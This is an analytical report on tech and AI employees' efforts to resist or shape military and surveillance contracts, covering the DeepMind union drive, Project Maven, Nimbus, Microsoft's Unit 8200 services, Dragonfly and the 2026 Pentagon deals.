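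Google declined on 20 May to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Its spokesperson described the request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees who wanted a union and those who did not.

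Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) reports, from a story in WIRED, that on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot. The committee is the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union. Staff expected to vote in the following months, and the vote had not taken place by 1 December.

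The committee may first have to decide who can vote. In another case, described in Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation's UK-based staff and their formal employer could not agree on whether the bargaining unit should include managers. The committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. The same question could arise at DeepMind. Bot Mutiny puts the group at about 1,000 people in "product-focused" roles, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) puts it at 1,200.

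According to the organisers Steinhorn interviewed, Google now argues that staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. That argument has a good basis in British law, because an employer that the committee orders to recognise a union only has to bargain about pay, hours and holidays. Google could still agree to discuss more.

A recognised union could still put pressure on Google by striking. British law protects a properly balloted strike if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms and conditions of employment or how an employer allocates work. A demand for a contractual right to decline military projects arguably qualifies. A demand that Google cancel its Pentagon contract probably doesn't, because a court could see it as a political dispute. The campaign has talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working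 on products such as Gemini. Staff who did this without a formal ballot would have little protection against dismissal.

The organisers may have more leverage than most employees. Steinhorn, whose account relies on the organisers and on Liguori, writes that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that the company worries about losing them. Liguori, who had worked on the union drive before she resigned, pointed out that models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance. But other current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018.

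A change in British law has made organising somewhat easier by giving unions a right of access to workplaces. Google is letting the union Prospect recruit at its British offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Organising is harder in the United States, where a union usually has to win a majority in an election at each company before the company has to bargain with it. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees launched in January 2021, is a minority union and can't negotiate a collective agreement for Google's staff. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 American tech workers and union staff who organise, and describes retaliation, including dismissals, as increasingly common. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns.

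### What stopped engineers from acting

The law sets the minimum protection an employee can count on, and many people who could refuse do not. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 115 people who build software, conducted between May and August 2022, and interviews with 21 of them. The researchers asked whether participants had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what happened next. Participants had a median of 15 years' coding experience. Because they chose to answer a survey about ethical concerns, the numbers can't show how common such concerns are.

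Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The concerns also differed in scope. When one man found an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, his employer quickly investigated and thanked him, because it also wanted the cranes to be safe. Another man, at a company that made payday loans, thought the business itself was wrong, and saw no point in raising a concern that amounted to asking the founders to close it. The more a concern threatened the organisation's purpose, the harder it was to resolve. An engineer's objection to a weapons contract is usually like the second man's.

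Some participants refused openly. One told his manager that he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update to hospital software, and that the manager would have to discipline or dismiss him. The company reconsidered the update. Others refused quietly. One, whose employer wanted software to get round spam filters, deliberately built it badly. A few moved to other projects while the original work went on, which was easier for those who were senior. One respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to take part in software projects involving military use, so an opt-out similar to the one DeepMind staff are asking for is evidently workable for at least one employer.

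Resignation usually changed nothing, because the company hired someone else. In two cases it may have ended the project. One man had been the only person on his project with serious programming skills. The other, a contractor, heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left.

Many participants said that money limited their power to act. People with savings or no dependants found it easier, and one could leave a job because his father's life insurance had paid out. Others feared a bad reference. When one interviewee raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told him that the sector was small and that his career there was "pretty much over". Friendly workplaces could discourage people from objecting as much as hostile ones, because people did not want to upset a boss they liked. One interviewee found it easier to object because he worked remotely and hardly knew his manager.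 Several described anxiety or depression, and one had been sick in the car park before going in to work.

These findings are gloomier than part of the research assumed. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), which invited programmers to take the survey, Widder wrote that software engineers were in such demand that they could leave with "only a small if any gap in employment or pay cut". That was probably true for many of them in May 2022, but it was not true for some of the survey's respondents, and the job market has since worsened. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey by researchers in Oslo, in which over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position.

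### Visas, shares and silence

Some consequences of refusing work fall much more heavily on AI staff than on other engineers. Many AI staff in the United States hold H-1B visas, which depend on their employer. A worker who loses the job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. One interviewee in the 2023 study said that Indian colleagues in this position take whatever job is available. Visa holders can hardly risk refusing work, even if they know more about a harmful use than anyone else on the team.

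Pay in shares creates a different problem. Employers typically grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages, often over four years. If an engineer with an $800,000 grant that vests evenly over four years resigns after one, she gives up $600,000, or $1.2 million if the company's value has doubled. Refusing therefore costs most at the fastest-growing companies, which are also likely to have the most capable models and the most new customers. An opt-out would let her refuse the work and keep the shares, which is a good reason to want one even if it never stops a project.

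Companies can also use shares to discourage departing employees from criticising them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence in how it would handle advanced AI, refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected to lose vested shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the agreements.

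DeepMind's researchers sign a contract when they join that, according to Steinhorn, bars them for life from expressing negative opinions about the company. Liguori, who made the contract public, looked for a clause as restrictive at other leading AI developers and found none. British law makes such a clause void where it would prevent someone from properly reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety, but a former employee who thinks a lawful deal is immoral isn't exempt. If she keeps to the clause, colleagues still working on the project won't hear her reasons. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend the clause in existing contracts, after Liguori spoke publicly.

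## What staff protest achieved from 2018 to 2025

An engineer who refuses lawful work on moral grounds usually has little legal protection, but her employer may still give way if keeping the work would cost more than dropping it. Staff can raise that cost most simply by leaving. If a specialist costs $500,000 to replace, counting recruitment, training and delay, twelve resignations would cost $6 million, which is a serious loss on a $9 million contract but trivial for a company with $100 billion in revenue. The fear of further departures matters more. If a company with 85,000 employees lost an extra 1% of them in a year, replacing those 850 people would cost $425 million at the same rate.

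Protest can also put off people who might have applied for jobs, though a company can rarely count them. Publicity draws in politicians, investors and ordinary customers who would otherwise never have heard of the contract. The customer may also come to doubt a divided supplier. A military that plans to depend on a company's software for ten years has to consider whether staff will let the company complete the contract. It may buy elsewhere or insist on terms that make withdrawal difficult, which would weaken later protests.

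### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into its intelligence work, starting with drone footage. Its roughly 1,100 drones produced far more video than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon wanted software to pick out objects in the images. Google won a contract that September. According to The Intercept (2018), the company tried to hide its involvement by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia.

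Most of Google's staff learned of the work in March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it. More than 4,000 employees, about one in twenty, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, on the grounds that "Google should not be in the business of war". Over 700 academics signed a separate letter. By most counts, about a dozen employees resigned, although Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number in the dozens.

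Google executives had played down Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been only about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. The contract mattered mainly to Google as a way into government cloud computing, where Amazon and Microsoft were far ahead.

On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google could do this without breaking an agreement or paying a penalty.

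The protest was very probably decisive in Google's choice not to renew its Maven contract. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) relays Gizmodo's account, from three people, of what Greene told staff at the meeting. She said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. Greene wanted to calm the employees, so she had some reason to flatter them. But she had also led the push for government contracts, and no other explanation for dropping a project with such prospects has emerged.

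A smaller refusal that spring may have had a more lasting effect. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that separates a customer's data from everyone else's and that the company needed for sensitive government work. Managers postponed the feature. Nine people were enough because they had the skills for a task the company had not finished, whereas most of the 4,000 who signed the letter had no work on Maven to withhold.

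The military kept using AI on drone footage after Google left. Palantir took over Google's part, and other firms joined the programme. Google's departure may have caused a delay, but it did not reduce the Pentagon's interest. Maven's funding rose from about $70 million at the start to $221 million in the 2020 financial year. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System from $480 million to $1.3 billion. That system, which American commanders later used in the Iran war, does much more than the image analysis Google worked on.

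The protesters had asked Google to leave the business of war, but they persuaded it to leave only one project. For anyone who hoped to keep AI out of drone operations, the protest failed.

### Google's AI Principles

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reports that Google promised not to build AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said the company would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

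Google's ban on weapons covered technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. Software that labels trucks in a drone video might not meet that description, even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target. Google could therefore have argued that its principles allowed Maven itself. It judged its own compliance, and the staff who had forced it to write the principles had no say in how it applied them.

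The principles did affect at least one decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The missing certifications alone might have been enough to make Google withdraw, and the postponed air gap may be one reason it lacked them. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal dispute with Amazon.

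By then Google was seeking Pentagon contracts again. A letter to the company from Senator Markey's office cites a November 2021 Wired article on the effort, and in December 2022 Google became one of four companies to share a contract worth up to $9 billion that replaced JEDI. It did this without changing its AI principles, which had never ruled out general cloud services for the military.

Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. The replacement text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). An engineer could point to the old text to show that a project was forbidden, but under the new text she would have to show that the oversight was not "appropriate", and the company decides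 what that means.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Fortune (2025) notes that the post never mentioned the old promises, and that a Google spokesperson asked about the change only referred to the post. The revision came two weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

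Google's argument had become easier to make since 2018. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to American defence agencies that November, so Google's restraint no longer kept the strongest models from the Pentagon, if it ever had. Staff also had less leverage. Google's parent company had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and Sum and colleagues describe layoffs across the industry that reached engineers as well as support staff.

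*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, traces Google's AI principles directly to the outcry over Project Maven. If that is right, staff pressure led Google to adopt a public restriction on military use that lasted six years and eight months. Google's removal of that restriction did not provoke a protest on the scale of 2018, but it did start the union drive at DeepMind in London.

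### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon to supply its ministries with cloud services and build data centres in Israel, under a contract worth about $1.2 billion. Israel had prepared for a protest before an organised campaign existed, and its officials said within weeks of the award that the companies would be unable to boycott the project.

The campaign began that October with an anonymous letter in the Guardian. More than 90 Google workers and 300 at Amazon had signed it internally, and they said they feared retaliation. They had known about the contract from the start, because the government announced it, but they did not know how its services would be used. Documents and training videos that The Intercept published in 2022 showed that Google was offering Israel its full range of machine-learning tools, but not what any agency did with them.

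Google has said that the contract covers ordinary government work and is not directed at classified or highly sensitive military or intelligence tasks. But in February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate said that "phenomenal things are happening in battle because of the Nimbus public cloud", and declined to give details. Employees had only these general statements to judge by.

Workers and outside supporters formed a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid and demonstrated at company conferences and offices. In March 2024 Google dismissed an engineer who had shouted during a company event that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide". It dismissed more workers after the April sit-ins. In June over 1,100 students and young workers from more than 120 universities pledged not to take jobs or internships at Google or Amazon until the companies gave up Nimbus.

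The Nimbus contract is still in place. Google more likely kept it, after giving up Maven, because it was harder to leave than because it was worth more. Google could let Maven expire, but dropping Nimbus would have meant breaking a long contract with a government, and probably a lawsuit. Nimbus's $1.2 billion over its initial seven years comes to about $170 million a year for both suppliers together, less than Google alone had once expected from Maven.

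The later protest also had less support at first. About 5% of Google's staff signed the Maven letter, while the 90 who signed in 2021 were fewer than one in a thousand. Fear of retaliation kept some people from signing, and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict divided employees more sharply than Maven had. Google could also take a firmer line in 2024, when it was cutting jobs, than in 2018, when it was hiring as fast as it could.

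The campaign kept the contract in the news for years. It may also have made executives warier of similar deals elsewhere, but outsiders could not have seen this, and the companies gave little sign of it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to both companies about their human rights commitments. A year later it reported that neither had given a substantive reply and that Amazon had not acknowledged the letter.

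### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft lost the Nimbus competition but still did a lot of business with the Israeli military under its standard commercial terms. Microsoft's most sensitive customer was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israeli intelligence. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

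The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects, and with Azure it began storing the calls of millions. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

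Microsoft said the meeting had been about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended for ten minutes, and that the company had never known of the surveillance. But some of its engineers had worked with the unit daily, and a few had served in it. An intelligence source said that nobody was supposed to tell managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the data was. The managers did know that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio, and the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". If so, the people closest to the project could have guessed its purpose, while colleagues in the United States who might have objected could not.

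Some of those colleagues were already protesting through No Azure for Apartheid, a group opposed to the company's sales to the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed two of the group's members in October 2024 (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*). Two more lost their jobs after protesting at the company's anniversary celebration in April 2025, and in May an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual developer conference. An earlier leak had given the protesters some evidence, showing that Azure supported the system the army uses to manage the population registry and movement of Palestinians (+972 Magazine, *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*).

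#### What Microsoft could see

In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that a first review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft acknowledged that the review was limited because the company could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

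The August report led to a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. This one concerned Microsoft's own servers, but the company still ruled out reading the customer's files because it promises privacy to everyone who stores data with it. The investigators instead used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

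Microsoft had promised not to look at the data its customers stored, but its records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it also used AI services. Those facts were consistent with the newspaper's account, but Microsoft could not tell from them whose voices were on the recordings or how officers used them.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain services to a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he thanked the Guardian because some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft had enough information to act only after people who knew what the customer was doing talked to reporters.

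Microsoft could act without proving misuse beyond doubt. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave ministry officials a chance to show that their use of the services complied with its terms. A supplier that cannot look inside a customer's files can still ask for an explanation and withdraw the service if the answer is poor. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the option to withdraw service under Nimbus. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, argues that the power to cut off a government's surveillance programme also gives a company new responsibilities.

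#### What the unit did next

Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved the data, as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings, out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the report and before Microsoft cut off its access. They said it planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the story. Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also says the data was moved before the cutoff.

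The surveillance probably continued somewhere, though nobody has published proof that Amazon received the recordings. The unit had seven weeks between the report and Microsoft's announcement in which it could have moved them, and one source had said it would have been cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers. By May 2026 other Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as office software, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Amazon and Google have less freedom to withdraw, so the next protest over the same work will probably be harder to win.

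#### How much staff contributed

The Guardian's investigation was the immediate cause of Microsoft's decision. The company had responded to months of protest with a review that cleared it, and it ordered the second review nine days after the newspaper published its investigation. The best-known protests came after that. On 26 August, seven people, including two current employees, occupied Smith's office, and police arrested them. Microsoft dismissed four employees that week over the sit-in and an encampment at its headquarters, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*.

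Protest still probably made a difference. It had prompted the first review, whose confident conclusion made the August report far more embarrassing. But sixty investors holding $80 million in shares had also asked Microsoft in July to examine how it monitored customers, and the company faced legal risk in Europe, where the servers were, so the effect of protest cannot be cleanly separated from these other pressures. Leaking may have been the most effective staff action. Somebody with access to Microsoft's internal documents leaked them, and some of the 11 sources were from Microsoft. Leakers take a serious legal risk and usually cannot claim credit.

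Staff also gained a better way to raise concerns. Microsoft set up an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review for employees who think a project breaks its policies, and it promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts. Its final report says the company is also looking at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that the report doesn't mention that the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers left. Globes says Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli office was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

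The protesters wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but it kept most of that work. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that they were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties a year after the encampment.

### Censored search and army headsets

Dragonfly, Google's censored search project for China, ended more completely. After the press reported on the project in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work. Some employees resigned. In December, the press reported that the project's leaders had withheld information from Google's privacy staff, who had objected to the project's use of search data from a Chinese website. The Dragonfly team lost access to the data, which it needed to build the product.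 In July 2019, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

Staff deserve a good deal of the credit for stopping Google's censored search engine for China, especially the privacy reviewers, who controlled something the project needed. Vice President Mike Pence had also publicly called on Google to stop, and the Chinese government had never promised to let the service operate. People in China went on using censored search engines from domestic companies, but Google, an American company, did not add another, and any extra surveillance its version would have made possible did not happen.

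Microsoft employees had less success in February 2019. They published a letter opposing a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt the company's HoloLens headsets for American soldiers in combat. They wrote that they had not signed up to develop weapons and wanted "a say in how our work is used". Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies to protect their citizens. In 2021 the army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a weapons company. Problems with the headsets did far more than the protest to end Microsoft's role.

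### The five cases compared

In all three cases where the company gave something up, it lost little by doing so. Google's Maven contract was about to expire, Dragonfly had no customers yet, and Microsoft's terms already forbade what Unit 8200 was reported to be doing. Staff in those cases also learned the important facts from reporters rather than from their managers. The last column of the table compares what happened with what the company would probably have done if its staff had stayed quiet.

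| Case | How staff learned | What staff did | What changed | What happened to the use | Credit to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Press reports | Letter with over 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Google let the contract lapse and banned AI for weapons until 2025 | Moved to Palantir and other firms | High |
| Dragonfly, 2018–2019 | Press reports | Letter with about 1,400 signatures, resignations, objections from privacy staff | Google ended the project | Google's version never launched, and Chinese firms still offer censored search | High, shared with politicians |
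| Army headsets, 2019 | Public contract | Open letter | Nothing | Continued, and passed to Anduril in 2025 for other reasons | None |
| Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Public announcement, then leaks | Letters, demonstrations, sit-ins, a student pledge | Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract | Continued with the same suppliers | None visible |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Press reports based partly on leaks from Microsoft | Leaks, disrupted events, an encampment, a sit-in | Microsoft ended some services and opened a reporting channel | Data left Microsoft, reportedly for Amazon | Moderate, mainly through leaks |

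## Staff objection to the Pentagon contracts of 2026

Google had worked on Project Maven for about six months before most of its employees heard of it. Staff at Google and OpenAI had more warning in February 2026, because the Pentagon publicly threatened Anthropic while still negotiating with their companies. They had a chance to object before either company signed anything for classified networks.

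### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In the week of the ultimatum to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter asking the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers said they had no connection to any AI company or political group. They verified every signature but let signers stay anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

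The signers were trying to solve a bargaining problem. If Google refuses the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepts them, Google loses the contract and the Pentagon still gets a model. If both refuse, the Pentagon has to soften its terms or do without two of the best suppliers. A company that dislikes the terms may therefore do whatever it expects its rival to do. The signers accused the Pentagon of exploiting this uncertainty, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Verified but anonymous signatures let employees show how many of them supported the letter without anyone having to go first.

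By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000, so an OpenAI employee was at least five times as likely to have signed, although much of Alphabet's workforce has nothing to do with AI. Gizmodo counted 96 OpenAI signers before the company announced its own agreement on 27 February. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) puts the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts it at almost a thousand. By then OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon, so the joint refusal that the letter asked for was no longer possible.

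A second letter came out on 27 February from unions and campaign groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, including the Alphabet Workers Union, No Tech for Apartheid and No Azure for Apartheid. They too urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. They also asked the companies to be open with workers about contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration and border agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). By May all three companies had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks.

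### The court brief for Anthropic

Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026) reports that within hours, 37 engineers, scientists and researchers from OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind asked to file an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of people outside the case. They signed as individuals. The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project.

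The signers wrote mainly as technical experts. They told the court that the best current AI systems cannot safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting and should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans. *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), by Protect Democracy, which filed the brief for them, quotes this passage. The signers accepted that such limits could be set in various ways, so the brief did not depend on the idea that a supplier must make the final decision.

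Alex Irpan, one of the signers, drew the same distinction in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026). He thinks the government may drop a contract whose limits it dislikes, and would not have objected if it had only cancelled Anthropic's. He objected to the supply-chain designation because it attacked the rest of the company's business. On the surveillance limit, he thinks Americans' privacy now depends partly on how much work it takes to gather everything the government holds on one citizen, and that AI could remove most of that work. He expected the risk to his career to be small, and decided there was no point in building a reputation if he would never use it to support something he believed in.

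Senior people seem to have found it easier to defend a competitor against punishment than to oppose their own employer's contract. Vice presidents and department heads at OpenAI signed another letter, which asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation. Signing the brief did not involve refusing any work. The brief probably had little influence on the case, since Judge Lin based her ruling for Anthropic largely on the government's conduct, but it did affect how Pentagon officials saw Google.

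### OpenAI's hurried agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after the Anthropic talks collapsed. According to Fortune (2026), Altman had told employees that the government was willing to write the company's red lines into the contract. He also publicly asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Many employees were unconvinced. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think the deal "was worth it" and that the amount of discussion inside the company was overwhelming. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT.

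Three days after signing, Altman conceded that the rush had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on additions to the agreement to ensure that the military would not use its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not rely on its services, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first addition as an explicit prohibition on domestic surveillance, one of the most contentious points in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

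Altman also gave employees a reason to accept the deal. According to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*, he predicted that xAI would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." This is the argument that a less careful supplier would otherwise take the work, and it had some support because xAI had already accepted all lawful uses.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned about a week after the deal. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that she said she was leaving on principle. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman had promised the additions to the deal before she left, so her resignation did not cause them. She was objecting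 partly to the lack of deliberation before the signing, which a later amendment could not fix.

The additions seem to have improved OpenAI's contract. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticised the wording of Google's contract, told Fortune in May that OpenAI's appeared to guarantee that the military would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. He warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undo the guarantee. Employees without access to the full text cannot verify the improvement.

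It is hard to say how much credit OpenAI's staff deserve, because the company also faced angry customers, critical press coverage and a rival chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called its approach "safety theater". But its employees had an advantage that Google's lacked two months later. OpenAI had announced the deal and defended it publicly, so they knew what they were objecting to. Any researcher who disliked it enough could also apply to Anthropic, which had just refused the same customer.

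### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Google had not yet signed in March, and some of its staff spent two months trying to stop it from ever signing. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, has published the most detailed account of the attempt. It gives only his side of several private conversations.

Turner first objected to a different contract. In January an officer of the Department of Homeland Security shot and killed a man named Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He wanted the company to stop. When the Pentagon began pressing AI developers for unrestricted terms, he objected to the Pentagon deal as well.

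Turner decided against a mass protest. Google had already ignored a large petition about its immigration contracts, and he judged that it would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left. He thought AI teams depended on a few people who were very hard to replace, so ten of those might be enough. He then reduced the number to one: Dean, who had criticised immigration enforcement on social media. Turner believed that Google could not do without him.

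Turner preferred one person to a group because Google could offer large bonuses to several senior employees who threatened to leave together, and the threat would collapse once a few accepted. Suppose a threat needs five people to hold firm and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. All five would hold firm only 33% of the time, so one person with a 50% chance of holding firm is more reliable. The drawback is that the outcome then depends entirely on that person's decision.

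#### The petition

In early February Dean suggested that Turner write to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. Dean then agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

When news of the ultimatum to Anthropic broke on 25 February, Turner was at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris. He asked two famous researchers there to support Anthropic publicly. Yoshua Bengio's office declined. Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage, and the association that ran the conference promised its members a vote on a public statement. It never held the vote. One reason it gave Turner was that Anthropic had by then said it would not give in.

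The next day Turner posted a message in DeepMind's internal discussion channel, calling on Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people responded with a heart. He thought Google frowned on organising through its large channels, so he wrote to them privately about a petition to Dean. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed it. According to The Decoder, The New York Times obtained a letter from Google AI staff to Dean, apparently the same petition, and reported more than 100 signers. The signers asked Google to adopt Anthropic's red lines, which ruled out surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner later regretted asking for protection only for Americans, because he had given up part of what he wanted before any negotiation began.

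#### The proposal

On 9 March Turner signed the court brief, recruited eight of its 18 signers from DeepMind, and persuaded Dean to sign. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name. Google did not, though Microsoft did.

Senior managers kept telling him not to worry, because the leadership shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo predicting that Google would sign. He argued that the company had complied with the government in smaller matters, held large public contracts, and faced antitrust cases that a hostile administration could press harder. By his account, the memo persuaded none of the managers.

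At lunch on 17 March, Turner brought Dean his 25-page framework of red lines and oversight. Several senior colleagues had told Turner they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner suggested that Dean lead the proposed Review Body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation.

On 1 April he sent the framework directly to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not respond at first. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. He explained that Google might sign much sooner and offered to fly to London to answer questions, but heard nothing more.

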